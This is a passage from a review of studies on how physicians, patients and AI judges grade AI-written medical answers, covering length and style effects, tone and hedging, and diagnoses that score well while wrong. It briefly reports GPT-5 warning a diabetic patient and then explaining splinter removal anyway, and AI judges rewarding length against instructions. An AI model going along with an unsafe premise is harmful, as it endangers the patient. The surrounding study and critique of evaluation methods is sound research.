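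In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied this method to votes on a website open only to clinicians. A clinician types in a question and sees answers from two randomly chosen AI models side by side, without the models' names. The clinician can ask follow-up questions, then votes for one model, a tie or neither, and may add a reason. By 1 November 2025, 357 clinicians had cast 1,571 votes on 12 models. Over 84% of those who gave their credentials were physicians. The median vote took 55 seconds.

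Only about a fifth of the questions concerned a clinical case or diagnosis, and AI wrote all the answers. The votes therefore show what clinicians like in AI answers, but not how much length contributes to AI's lead over physicians.

Preferred answers had a median of 4,386 characters, 15% more than the 3,804 for the others. To test whether length itself explained the preference, Wu and colleagues added style terms to the model. For length, headers, lists and bold type, they divided the difference between the two answers' values by the sum of those values, so an answer twice as long as the other gets a length value of 1/3. They then rescaled every difference so that 1 equals one standard deviation.

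The table's last column converts each weight into the chance that an answer wins if it is one standard deviation ahead on that feature and the two answers are otherwise evenly matched. For bold type, the odds are $e^{0.631} \approx 1.88$, so the chance is 1.88/2.88, or 65%.

| Feature | Weight (95% confidence interval) | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Bold type | 0.631 (0.297 to 1.008) | 65% |
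| Lists | −0.399 (−0.751 to −0.053) | 40% |
| Length | 0.118 (−0.073 to 0.322) | 53% |
| Citations | 0.113 (−0.096 to 0.316) | 53% |
| Headers | 0.085 (−0.057 to 0.219) | 52% |

Clinicians favoured answers with more bold type and, though the evidence was weaker, fewer lists. One praised an answer for having "more information instead of just a list". The preference for bold may be practical, since a bold diagnosis is easier to find in 4,000 characters of text.

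Wu and colleagues conclude that length does not meaningfully contribute to perceived quality once the other factors are controlled. Their interval is too wide to support that conclusion, because at its upper end the longer answer would have a 58% chance of winning. Longer answers also have room for more bold text, so controlling for bold text would remove any advantage that length brings through it. A small group of users cast many of the votes, so the weights may partly reflect those clinicians' tastes.

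#### The ranking after adjustment

Wu and colleagues describe the ranking as stable because the ratings with and without style terms had a correlation of 0.96. However, adding the style terms moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from second to first and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking from first to third, with GPT-4o in second. The published ratings cover ten models and omit Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had few votes.

| Model | Rating | Style-adjusted rating |
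|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1139 | 1093 |
| GPT-4o | 1119 | 1110 |
| Llama 3.1 Sonar (Perplexity) | 1041 | 1051 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1031 | 1023 |
| o3-mini | 1011 | 1022 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1004 | 995 |
| o1 | 987 | 994 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 976 | 964 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 882 | 932 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 810 | 823 |

The new order at the top means little, because most of these ratings have a margin of error of 30 to 70 points. A correlation can stay high even if every gap between models shrinks, and the gap between Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 257 points to 161. On the usual rating scale, where 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one, this lowers Gemini's expected share of wins against Claude from 81% to 72%. By this estimate, the five style features account for more than a third of Gemini's lead, although the margins of error make that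 fraction very uncertain.

### Physicians and AI judges on the same answers

Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured the length effect in scores instead of votes. Community health workers in Rwanda wrote questions asking for help with clinical decisions, and five AI models and local clinicians answered them. The human graders were six general practitioners from a Rwandan district hospital, each with three to five years of experience. Four scored the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, and the other two led discussions whenever a pair of scores differed by more than one point. Five AI judges scored the same answers on the same criteria.

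The researchers report the length effect as an odds ratio. For the physicians it was 1.20 (95% credible interval, 1.16 to 1.24), so an answer one standard deviation longer than another had 1.20 times the odds of a higher score. For an answer two standard deviations longer, the effect applies twice:

$$1.20^2 = 1.44 \qquad \frac{1.44}{1 + 1.44} \approx 59\%$$

If a physician had a 50% chance of giving the shorter answer at least a 4, the chance for the longer one would be 59%. The same odds ratio raises a 90% chance only to 93%, so length makes less difference when most answers already get high marks.

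| Who scored the answers | Odds ratio per standard deviation of length | Even chance becomes, at two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 1.20 | 59% |
| MedGemma | 1.11 | 55% |
| GPT-5 | 1.20 | 59% |
| GPT-OSS | 1.98 | 80% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2.57 | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.38 | 92% |

The physicians and AI judges all scored the same answers, so they all had access to any useful content in the longer ones. Gemini's much higher figure therefore means that it rewarded either length itself or content that the physicians valued less, even though the prompt instructed every AI judge not to let length affect the scores.

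The physicians' 1.20 could come entirely from useful content. It is also an average over criteria that length should affect in opposite ways. A longer answer is less likely to omit something important but more likely to include something irrelevant, and sizeable effects of both kinds could offset each other in the average.

Length affected these physicians' scores much less than whether a human or an AI wrote the answer. The odds of a higher score were 2.65 times as high for human answers as for AI answers.

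### Why the estimates differ

#### Orthodontic advice and childhood rashes

Ozcan and Allaf (2026), in *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns*, found one of the strongest length effects, a correlation of 0.75 between word count and total score. Three orthodontists, who are dental specialists rather than physicians, scored AI replies to invented patients' worries about treatment without knowing which model had written them.

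On the 60 English scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average score, 4.04 out of 5, compared with 3.86 for GPT-4o and 3.85 for Claude Opus 4.5. Its replies averaged 547 words, about twice as many as GPT-4o's 288 and Claude's 265. Adjusting for length eliminated Gemini's lead over Claude.

| Quality scored | Gemini's lead over Claude | After length adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.559 | −0.073 |
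| Personalisation | 0.256 | −0.096 |
| Empathy | 0.232 | −0.060 |
| Patient-centredness | 0.072 | −0.153 |
| Safety | 0.028 | −0.012 |
| Accuracy | 0.006 | 0.044 |
| Total | 0.192 | −0.065 |

Lahut, Erdede and Sezer Yamanel (2026), in *Comparative Expert Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models for Pediatric Rash Diagnosis*, found almost no length effect in a task much closer to a diagnostic explanation. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok each received 15 cases with a short history and photographs, and gave a most likely diagnosis, a ranked differential and advice on immediate management. Three paediatricians scored the 45 responses for clinical usefulness and safety, and for the quality of the information. All correlations between these scores and the measures of length and readability were between −0.10 and 0.10.

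With only 45 responses, the study could easily have missed a true correlation of 0.2 or 0.3, but not one as strong as the orthodontists'. Gemini wrote the longest responses, averaging 758 words. Grok wrote the shortest, averaging 518 words, but had the highest average scores by a small margin.

The paediatricians did not know which model had written each response, but they knew the correct diagnosis because they had been on the team that treated the children. They could see at once when a long, orderly response was wrong. All three models missed a case of porphyria, a disorder that can make skin blister in sunlight, and each averaged 2 out of 5 for it. Graders who have to work out the diagnosis themselves might rely more on how thorough a response looks.

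Layout also varied less than it might have because the prompt gave the three models the same headings. Even the model with the shortest explanations averaged over 500 words, so the study can't show how the paediatricians would have scored a brief one.

#### What the form asks about

The orthodontists' scores correlated with reply length at 0.84 for comprehensiveness, but only 0.26 for accuracy and 0.21 for safety. Covering more of a patient's questions takes more words, but a short reply can still be fully accurate. Checklists that give points for each listed item reward length for the same reason. The correlation for accuracy is also low partly because 88% of the scores were 4 or 5 and the orthodontists hardly agreed on which replies deserved lower ones.

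Zhao, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, also found a weak link between length and accuracy scores. Three physicians who specialise in rare lymphatic disorders scored AI answers to patients' questions, and their accuracy scores had a correlation of 0.167 with answer length. The researchers describe this as not significant, but if the answers were independent, a correlation of that size would have a p-value of about 0.04 with 150 answers and 0.03 with the full set of 175. The link was probably real but small, and longer answers may simply have been more accurate.

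Raters who are asked to score completeness don't always give longer answers higher scores. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, longer answers about recovery from back surgery scored slightly lower for completeness (correlation −0.22) and quality (−0.24). Length had no link with accuracy or safety.

#### Short answers and long ones

In the back-surgery comparison, average answer length ranged from 294 words for ChatGPT to 462 for Claude. Answers this long may already contain most of what graders look for, and more text could make them harder to use. Extra words are more likely to add missing information when an answer is much shorter.

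*Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models on Indication Criteria* covers AI answers about when to replace an arthritic hip, judged against a German guideline. With each doubling of word count, the odds of a higher accuracy rating were about 10 times as high, even after adjustment for which AI system wrote the answer (95% confidence interval, 3.6 to 29.7). But the answers were very short, averaging 62 words for GPT-4 and 78 for GPT-4o. The researchers say that longer answers may have looked more comprehensive merely because they were longer. They also note that GPT-4 had accuracy ratings similar to GPT-4o's with 20% fewer words.

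*Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions* found a correlation of 0.36 between word count and quality, which came mainly from the specialists' answers. Those answers had a median of only 47 words. A chatbot's style can't explain the link among them, but the longer ones may have been better because the specialists put more effort into them.

The orthodontic replies are an exception, since Gemini scored higher by writing over 500 words. The form scored comprehensiveness, empathy and personalisation separately, so the length could raise several scores.

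#### Patients' views on length

Patients also seem to prefer a middle length. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, Vedder, Blank and colleagues (2025) asked 189 German patients to rate answers to questions about weight-loss surgery without telling them who wrote each answer. The patients rated length from 1 (far too short) to 5 (far too long), with 3 as the ideal. GPT-4o's answers averaged 3.4, and two human experts' answers averaged 2.4.

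Patients therefore found the AI's answers slightly too long and the experts' slightly too short. The published average lengths are 607 characters for the AI and 262 for the experts, but these averages give the 13 hard questions as much total weight as the 97 easy ones. Over all 200 questions, the averages are about 584 and 228. If these ratings rose evenly with length, the ideal answer would be around 440 characters. Most of the estimates above assume a single straight-line effect of length, so they would miss a preference for medium-length answers.

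Another surgical expert graded the same answers without knowing their source. For easy questions, the expert gave the top mark for overall quality to 90% of the AI's answers and 62% of the humans'. The expert found accuracy and completeness similar, so something else apparently raised the AI's overall marks. Its answers to these questions were three times as long, and length is a plausible explanation, as is a friendlier or clearer style. These ratings came from only one grader.

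### What a length adjustment removes

Ozcan and Allaf conclude that Gemini's unadjusted lead may mainly reflect the length of its replies. The extra words may have contained useful advice, so the lead may still have been deserved.

Suppose graders give one point for every 100 words of useful content and ignore padding completely. Suppose also that useful content and padding vary independently and by the same amount from answer to answer. If researchers know only the total length, they will estimate a length effect of

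$$\frac{V_{\text{useful}}}{V_{\text{useful}} + V_{\text{padding}}} = \frac{1}{2}$$

or half a point per 100 words, where each $V$ is the variance in the number of words of that kind. They will find this effect even though no grader rewards length itself. Now suppose model A writes 200 more words than model B. The adjustment subtracts one point from A's lead, whatever those words contain.

| A's 200 extra words | Lead that A deserves | Lead after adjustment |
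|---|---|---|
| All useful | 2 points | 1 point |
| Half useful, half padding | 1 point | 0 points |
| All padding | 0 points | −1 point |

In the second case, the adjustment removes a lead that A fully deserves, just as it removed Gemini's. In the third, A seems worse than B even though their answers contain the same useful content. We therefore can't conclude from an adjusted score of zero or below that graders had been rewarding length alone.

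The same problem affects the reasons that clinicians gave in MedArena. Of the 153 votes with a written reason, about a third cited depth and detail, and fewer cited accuracy. Wu and colleagues argue that clinicians must have meant something subtler than the amount of text, since length was not a significant predictor. They may be right, but adding detail takes words, so holding length constant removes some of the detail that clinicians said they valued.

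#### Comparing lengths that one model never wrote

The orthodontic study's adjustment has another weakness, because the models' replies barely overlapped in length. Claude's longest English reply had 355 words and GPT-4o's had 357, while three-quarters of Gemini's had at least 471. One of the study's analyses estimated each model's score at the average length of all the English replies, about 367 words, which was longer than any English reply from Claude or GPT-4o.

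The adjustment therefore assumes that Claude's scores would have risen with length at the same rate as Gemini's. Gemini's replies supply nearly all the evidence for that rate because they account for about 92% of the within-model variation in length among the English replies. The assumption clearly failed for comprehensiveness, where the relationship between length and score differed between models (p < 0.001).

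Even the reversal in the total score depends on the method. It was significant in the researchers' main analysis (p = 0.017), but in another the three models did not differ significantly after adjustment for length (p = 0.076). The data support the claim that Gemini's lead was associated with longer replies, but are much weaker evidence that Claude would have matched or beaten Gemini at equal length.

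In comparisons between AI and human answers, the lengths can overlap even less. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, three physiotherapists rated one AI reply of about 290 words and one human reply of 55. Their median rating for comprehensiveness was 5 for the AI reply and 2 for the human reply. With only one reply from each source, the effects of length and authorship can't be separated.

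#### What the adjustment leaves in

An adjustment can also remove too little, because it covers only the features that researchers measure. MedArena's style terms count characters, headers, list items and bold passages, and record whether an answer has citations. They don't measure how smoothly the sentences read, how confident they sound or how well the answer is organised. If one model writes more elegantly than another and clinicians prefer this, most of the advantage remains in its strength score.

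Both errors can affect the same comparison. Adjusting for length may remove the credit a model earned for useful detail but keep the credit it got for graceful writing, so the adjusted figure may be no closer to clinical quality than the original. The true value may also lie outside the range between the two figures. In the example where A's extra words were all padding, the unadjusted comparison correctly showed no lead for A, and the adjustment created a deficit.

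### Padding and trimming at fixed content

An experiment could separate length from content by changing one and not the other. Researchers would write several versions of the same diagnostic explanation and give each physician one of them at random. The short explanation of the invented chest-pain case could have four:

| Version | Clinical content | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Short |
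| Padded | Original, with findings repeated in other words | Long |
| Extended | Original plus relevant findings, such as the high blood pressure | Long |
| Bold | Original, with the leading diagnosis in bold | Short |

If physicians scored the padded version higher than the original, the difference would be due to length alone. Comparing the padded and extended versions would show how much useful content adds to the score at equal length. Bold type is the easiest feature to test because adding it doesn't change the words.

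Padding has to be written carefully, because a physician may take pain more seriously if the text says twice that it was severe. AI answers also tend to be padded with unlikely diagnoses and general cautions rather than repetition, and physicians may disagree about whether these count as content. Before the experiment, clinicians who won't grade the explanations could list every medical claim in each version to confirm that the original and padded texts make the same ones.

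The experiment would also have to be fairly large. Among the Rwandan physicians, a difference in length of two standard deviations had an odds ratio of 1.44, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations in score. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size, the experiment would need about 390 physicians per version if each rated a single text.

None of the studies discussed above varied length while keeping content fixed. The study of AMIE in a primary care clinic came close by giving AMIE's plans and the clinicians' plans the same length and layout. But the raters saw only the edited plans, so the results can't show how much the original length would have changed the ratings. Zhao and colleagues note that controlled changes in length have already exposed biases in AI judges, and recommend the same approach for answers to patients.

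Researchers could also use trimming to test whether length hides mistakes. They could take the long explanation of the chest-pain case, cut everything the argument doesn't need but keep the X-ray error, and ask one group of physicians to grade the full text and another the trimmed one. If the trimmed text scored lower and more physicians noticed the error, the extra words had been making the error harder to notice.

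## Polish, confidence and hedging in the wording

Nobody appears to have tested wording directly by giving physicians the same diagnostic explanation in smoother, more assertive or more hedged versions and comparing the grades. In *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 37 physicians score and rank case analyses by doctors and language models, but they compared different authors rather than different wordings of one analysis. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* varied the source label and a visual annotation on the image, but not the phrasing of the advice.

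All the evidence in this section is indirect. Most of it comes from readers who were not physicians, and the physicians in these studies were editing notes, taking advice or judging replies to patients.

### Assertive tone and missed errors

The best-known experiment on tone, in Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo's *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), used five language models that are now long out of date. The models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions, with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and unsure. Crowdworkers, all native English speakers, then marked the errors in each answer. The researchers checked a smaller sample themselves to estimate the true error rate, and left out answers in which the model refused the request.

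| Instructed tone | Answers with factual errors, crowdworkers' count | Answers with factual errors, researchers' count |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. They caught less than a tenth as many errors as the researchers in those answers, but more than half as many in cautious ones.

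The models wrote new answers for each instruction, so the answers differed in more than tone. The cautious ones tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers' percentages match 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones, which is too few to establish that the assertive answers had a higher true error rate. The researchers could also see the tone of the answers they were checking. But even if the true rates were equal, the crowdworkers still marked errors about three times as often in the cautious answers.

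Physicians might do better than the crowdworkers, who earned £0.60 for checking a pair of answers. The instructions asked the crowdworkers to look facts up, but many may not have done so. A physician who already knows that a normal chest X-ray can't exclude an aortic dissection can catch the error in the invented chest-pain case without looking anything up. For a rare disease outside their specialty, physicians may need to look facts up too.

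Hosking and colleagues also varied the complexity of the language, which is the closest they came to testing polish. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in 4.4% of answers with long words and technical terms and in 5.1% of answers in childlike language, so elaborate wording had little effect on how often they marked errors. We can't tell from the experiment how clumsy grammar would affect judgments of a text, because fewer than 1% of the models' answers in an earlier round had fluency errors.

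### Confident explanations of uncertain answers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, controlled the content more tightly by fixing the answer and changing only the explanation. They first recorded the probability that a model assigned to its own answer, then had it explain that answer in nine ways, combining low, medium or high confidence in the opening words with three lengths. Across the main experiments, the readers were 301 US residents recruited online, most of whom had no expertise in the exam-style and trivia questions. They saw the explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was correct.

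Steyvers and colleagues found that readers overestimated how often the models' answers were right when they saw the default explanations. Longer explanations made readers more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. This supports the length estimates from physicians' scores, although longer explanations may also have offered more arguments. Readers' confidence also varied with how much uncertainty the wording expressed. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's own probability, readers' estimates moved closer to that probability, and readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

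However, a reader's confidence in a diagnosis is different from their rating of the explanation. A physician could think a diagnosis is probably right and still give the explanation a low mark for justifying it badly.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 participants each answered eight medical questions that most laypeople would find too hard. They had help from GPT-4o mini, which was wrong on four of the questions. Every group saw the same answers, word for word. One group saw only the answers, while the others also saw the model's uncertainty as one score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or red shading on individual words.

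Shading the doubtful words made participants agree with the model more often. Scores for each step made them less likely to check the answer elsewhere, perhaps because a text with its weak spots marked seems to have been checked already. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. If physicians react the same way, they could check an explanation with a few visible doubts less closely than one with none. But these displays used scores and colours, and readers may respond differently to doubt expressed in words.

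Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that tested specific phrases. Readers relied less on a model's wrong answers when it wrote "I'm not sure, but...". The impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." had less effect. Because the two phrases express about the same doubt, this is some of the better evidence that phrasing itself has an effect.

#### Do lay results apply to physicians?

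In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice and could then change their diagnosis. They switched in only 139 of the 1,384 cases (10%) where they were wrong and the AI was right, and kept their own answer in 487 of the 569 cases (86%) where they were right and the AI was wrong. The researchers note that a general audience classifying paintings by period had followed an AI more readily.

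The dermatologists kept their own answer about as often when it was wrong as when it was right, so the 86% mostly reflects a tendency to stick with a first answer rather than skill at spotting bad advice. Physicians in *Do as AI say* often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice, especially those with less expertise in reading X-rays. Neither experiment varied the tone of the advice, and a grader has no first answer to defend unless the researchers ask for one. Results from laypeople are therefore a reason to test physicians, but a poor guide to how large the effect would be.

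### Two kinds of hedging

Some hedging is necessary in medicine. A writer expressing calibrated uncertainty states how likely something is, and preferably why and what would settle it. Blanket caution, such as "further evaluation may be needed", fits almost any patient, so it gives the next doctor nothing to act on. It protects the writer because no later finding can prove it wrong.

The invented chest-pain case shows the difference. The patient's ECG and first troponin are normal forty minutes after the pain began, and one sentence of the explanation addresses a possible heart attack.

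| Version | Sentence | Why a grader might reward it | Why a grader might punish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | "The normal ECG and troponin rule out a heart attack." | Decisive and easy to act on | False, because it is too early to know |
| Calibrated | "A heart attack is less likely with a normal ECG and troponin, but forty minutes is too early to rule it out." | Weighs the findings and states their limit | Can read as indecisive |
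| Vague | "A heart attack, among other causes, remains possible, and further evaluation may be needed." | Modest and open-minded | Uses none of the patient's findings |

A grader who knows that the scan showed a dissection might even prefer the version that dismissed a different diagnosis with certainty, although that inference was wrong when the writer made it.

The form can also reward the wrong version. On a yes-or-no item for "considers alternatives", the vague sentence would pass because it leaves a heart attack open, and the calibrated sentence would pass too. The certain sentence might fail because it leaves no alternative open. Such an item rewards hedging itself, so a writer could get the point by adding "other diagnoses cannot be excluded" to any text. R-IDEA avoids this by requiring objective findings for an alternative, so the vague sentence would get no points for its explanation.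 But the certain and calibrated sentences both cite two findings and would both get the full two points, although only one of them is true.

*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) includes a five-point item for uncertainty. False certainty scores 1, a generic hedge scores 2, naming the source of the doubt scores 3, and confidence in proportion to the evidence scores 4. A 5 also requires saying what would reduce the doubt, where relevant, or why nothing can at present. In the chest-pain case, a second troponin test at three hours could reduce it. Nobody has yet tested whether physicians can apply the rubric consistently.

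#### What a single case can't show

A grader can judge whether "less likely" suits the evidence, but can't tell from one patient whether a stated probability was accurate. As Jiang and colleagues note, that takes predictions and outcomes from many cases. Suppose that 10 of every 100 patients with these findings turn out to be having a heart attack. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome, which is 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 if not:

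$$\text{Brier score} = 0.1\,(1-p)^2 + 0.9\,p^2$$

If 10 of 100 patients have a heart attack, a writer who always puts the probability at 10% gets a Brier score of 0.09, where lower is better. A writer who commits to nothing, which could be expressed as 50%, scores 0.25. One who always rules out a heart attack scores 0.10, almost as good as the calibrated writer, despite missing all ten. A statistical score like this therefore penalizes vagueness readily, but it needs extra weight for dangerous misses to penalize false certainty enough.

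#### How clinicians treat hedges

Clinicians seem to want more hedging than AI gives them, at least in notes they sign. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compares AI-drafted notes with the versions clinicians finalised. Where clinicians rewrote the text, they added hedges more often than they removed them, with both AI systems studied. Counting hedges can't show whether they were correcting overconfident drafts or protecting themselves in case a signed note came up in a complaint.

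Physicians can apparently agree on hedging about as well as on other criteria. In the HealthBench data that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed, physicians disagreed on 19.2% of cases for the hedging criteria, the lowest rate of seven groups. The highest was 30.0%, for seeking missing context. The low rate for hedging could mean that more replies clearly passed, leaving less room for disagreement.

In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people seeking health information, messages about the risks of language models lowered every kind of trust the researchers measured, from belief in the models' competence to willingness to follow their advice. Participants were highly confident in deciding when to use a model, whether or not they saw the messages. A general warning lowers trust in both good and bad answers. The wording in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues was more useful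 because it varied with the model's confidence in each answer.

#### Changing the tone without changing the claim

Hedging is harder to test than length or bold type. Replacing "less likely" with "ruled out" changes the medical claim as well as the tone, so a physician who rates the second version lower may be right to do so. A fair test has to keep the stated likelihood the same, for example by comparing "I think a heart attack is less likely" with "A heart attack is clearly less likely". Researchers could check that both wordings express the same likelihood with a tool like the one in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), which converts hedging phrases into confidence scores.

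Polishing a text can accidentally change its claims. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) built a benchmark to test whether language models preserve diagnostic uncertainty when they rewrite clinical text. One of their prompts, for rewriting the text in plain language for patients, explicitly tells the model not to make hedged statements definite. Anyone who used a model to polish an explanation would need the same instruction, and a clinician to check the result.

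### Corrections that get lost

A correct, well-worded statement can still fail if the reader doesn't notice it. For *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1,100 patients' questions from a Reddit forum. Each question rested on a false or unsafe assumption that a clinician had corrected. They gave 100 of these to language models. GPT-5 addressed a false assumption in 88 of its replies, but in 73 it also gave advice that went along with one.

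In the paper's example, a 67-year-old woman with diabetes has a red, injured toe and asks how to remove a splinter. She needs to be seen in person immediately. GPT-5 warns her not to try removing it if the toe is red or swollen, then explains how to remove it.

Physicians who reviewed the replies found that the rest of the text often "drowned out" the correction. They looked closely at ten GPT-5 replies that contained a correction, and in three of them it took up 5% of the text or less. In the longer of the two invented chest-pain explanations, which is about 150 words long, 5% would be about seven words.

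Ten replies are a small sample, and the reviewers judged what patients would take away without testing any patients. Physicians reading a colleague's explanation would also be better than patients at finding the sentence that matters. Still, GPT-5's reply would earn the point for a checklist item such as "warns against removing the splinter", no matter how little the warning stood out. An item about clarity could detect that problem.

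### How much credit clear writing deserves

The best argument for letting prose affect a grade is that doctors write explanations so that someone else can act on them, often in a hurry, and a warning protects nobody if the next doctor overlooks it. Clear writing also makes mistakes easier to see. For example, a sentence that wrongly rules out a dissection on the basis of a normal X-ray is easy to challenge because it states its reason.

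Clarity should not make up for a bad inference, but it could if raters gave a single mark for overall quality. Jiang and colleagues therefore score clarity separately from reasoning, and don't treat brevity as a virtue in itself. They also flag safety-critical errors separately, and the flag stays whatever the other scores are.

Their optional total is less careful. It averages seven domains, each of which is the average of its own items. Clarity is one of three items under communication, while the validity of the reasoning is one of four items under reasoning process. If every item applies, raising clarity from 1 to 5 adds

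$$\frac{4}{3 \times 7} \approx 0.19$$

points to the total, and raising validity from 1 to 5 adds

$$\frac{4}{4 \times 7} \approx 0.14$$

A serious reasoning error would usually lower other items too, and the rubric lets researchers set different weights in advance. But by default, neat presentation counts slightly more than sound inference, which seems hard to defend for a diagnostic explanation.

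Separate rating items also work only if graders judge them separately. Hosking and colleagues tested this by showing crowdworkers some answers that belonged to a different question. Pairing an answer with the wrong question makes it irrelevant but no less factual, yet the crowdworkers also marked these answers down for factual errors. Physicians may be better at keeping the two judgments separate.

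Asking about specific errors first may help. In the same crowdworker study, overall scores matched the errors more closely when people had checked for specific errors than when they gave only a general score. A form for diagnostic explanations could put questions about whether each inference holds before questions about how clear or how good the text is.

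## High scores checked against the diagnosis and the inference

An explanation with a high score can still name the wrong disease, or name the right one for a bad reason. It can also give good reasons that the model did not use to reach its answer. The table shows how each failure could arise in the invented chest-pain case, where the man had an aortic dissection.

| Failure | Example | Can a reader detect it? |
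|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis | "The leading diagnosis is acute coronary syndrome." | Yes, if the reader knows the final diagnosis. Otherwise the reader has to work the case out independently. |
| Unsound argument for a right diagnosis | "Aortic dissection is most likely, because a normal troponin at forty minutes rules out a heart attack." | Yes, with enough medical knowledge and time to check each step. |
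| Sound argument that did not produce the answer | The text cites the difference in arm pressures, but the model answers "dissection" whenever a case mentions pain through to the back. | No. Someone has to change the case and run the model again. |

An answer key shows only whether the diagnosis is right. It may even make an unsound argument harder to notice, because a grader who already knows the diagnosis is right has less reason to question the steps.

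### Rare cases with fewer and fewer clues

In CLExEval, a study by Ajmal M. and colleagues, clinicians removed clues from 40 rare cases to prepare five versions of each. GPT-4o-mini and HuatuoGPT-o1, a small medical model, diagnosed all 200 versions. Two graders scored each of the 400 answers on seven dimensions, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, for a total of 5,600 scores. The paper attributes these scores to expert physicians, although two of the four graders were senior interns.

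The paper gives each model's accuracy only for the full cases and the hardest version. It also reports the percentage of wrong answers at each level that had mentioned the right diagnosis along the way, and only one set of whole numbers fits all those percentages.

| Version | What the clinicians removed | GPT-4o-mini correct | HuatuoGPT-o1 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full case | Nothing | 38 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
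| Level 0 | The name of the diagnosis | 26 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Level 1 | The strongest clue as well | 25 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Level 2 | The two strongest clues | 12 of 40 | 17 of 40 |
| Level 3 | Most major clues, including some details of age, sex and timing | 13 of 40 | 9 of 40 |

GPT-4o-mini diagnosed 12 fewer cases correctly when the clinicians removed only the name of the disease. Its 95% accuracy on the full cases therefore came partly from reading the answer in the text.

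The average scores over all five versions show how much an overall score can hide:

| | GPT-4o-mini | HuatuoGPT-o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 114 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Diagnostic precision | 0.713 | 0.654 |
| Differential reasoning | 0.876 | 0.552 |
| Justification depth | 0.874 | 0.719 |
| Communication | 0.938 | 0.777 |
| All seven dimensions | 0.867 | 0.699 |

GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.867 overall even though it got 43% of the diagnoses wrong. It was only slightly more accurate than HuatuoGPT-o1, but scored far higher overall because it did much better on the other dimensions. Part of that advantage came from the prompt. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini an example and told it to explain its thinking like a senior diagnostician teaching a junior doctor, but did neither for HuatuoGPT-o1.

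#### Did the prose mislead the graders?

Ajmal M. and colleagues call their result an "evaluation illusion", in which a fluent explanation seems convincing even though the diagnosis is wrong. They measure it by subtracting the precision score from the communication score. For GPT-4o-mini at Level 3, the difference is 0.881 − 0.453 = 0.428.

A large gap indicates that the graders recognised that an answer was both well written and wrong, at least on a form that scored the two separately. If the prose had misled them, they would have given the wrong diagnoses high marks for precision, and the gap would have shrunk.

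The human graders almost certainly knew the right answers, though, because clinicians had established the diagnosis for every case beforehand and the full version named it. CLExEval therefore can't show how often a physician who doesn't know the answer would accept a fluent wrong one. The claim of an illusion has better support for automated judges, which also had the right diagnosis. One such judge, GPT-4o-mini, passed 47.9% of the answers that the human graders had failed on some dimension.

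The scores for justification are harder to interpret. GPT-4o-mini never scored below 0.50 on this dimension, even when its diagnosis was wrong, whereas HuatuoGPT-o1 often scored 0.25. The graders may have given GPT-4o-mini credit for sounding like a good clinician, but some of those marks may have been fair. Without the decisive clues, the remaining findings may point to a more common disease, and a careful doctor would then argue for the wrong diagnosis too. A second panel that saw only the reduced cases could decide which diagnosis the remaining evidence best supported.

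The paper also reports rank correlations with diagnostic precision of 0.482 for communication and 0.692 for justification depth. Better-written answers therefore tended to be more accurate, although the link was loose. The figure for justification probably overstates how well a good argument predicts a correct diagnosis, because the rubric gives full marks for precision only to answers that are correct and "well-justified". The same graders also gave both scores, so a grader who knew the diagnosis was wrong may have marked the argument down for it.

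In 59 of GPT-4o-mini's 86 wrong answers, the right diagnosis appeared in the reasoning but not as the conclusion. Ajmal M. and colleagues treat this as a mismatch between reasoning and output. But the prompt called for three to five candidate diagnoses, so many of these answers may simply have included the right disease as a candidate and then ruled it out. A grader using the Bond score could have given some of these answers a 5, because that scale accepts the true diagnosis anywhere on the list.

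Both models are small and old by 2026 standards. The researchers tried GPT-5.1 in a pilot but left it out because it did not write out its reasoning step by step. Newer models might make fewer mistakes on these cases, but the graders' ability to spot a mistake when they know the answer shouldn't depend much on the model.

### Full marks with dangerous diagnoses missing

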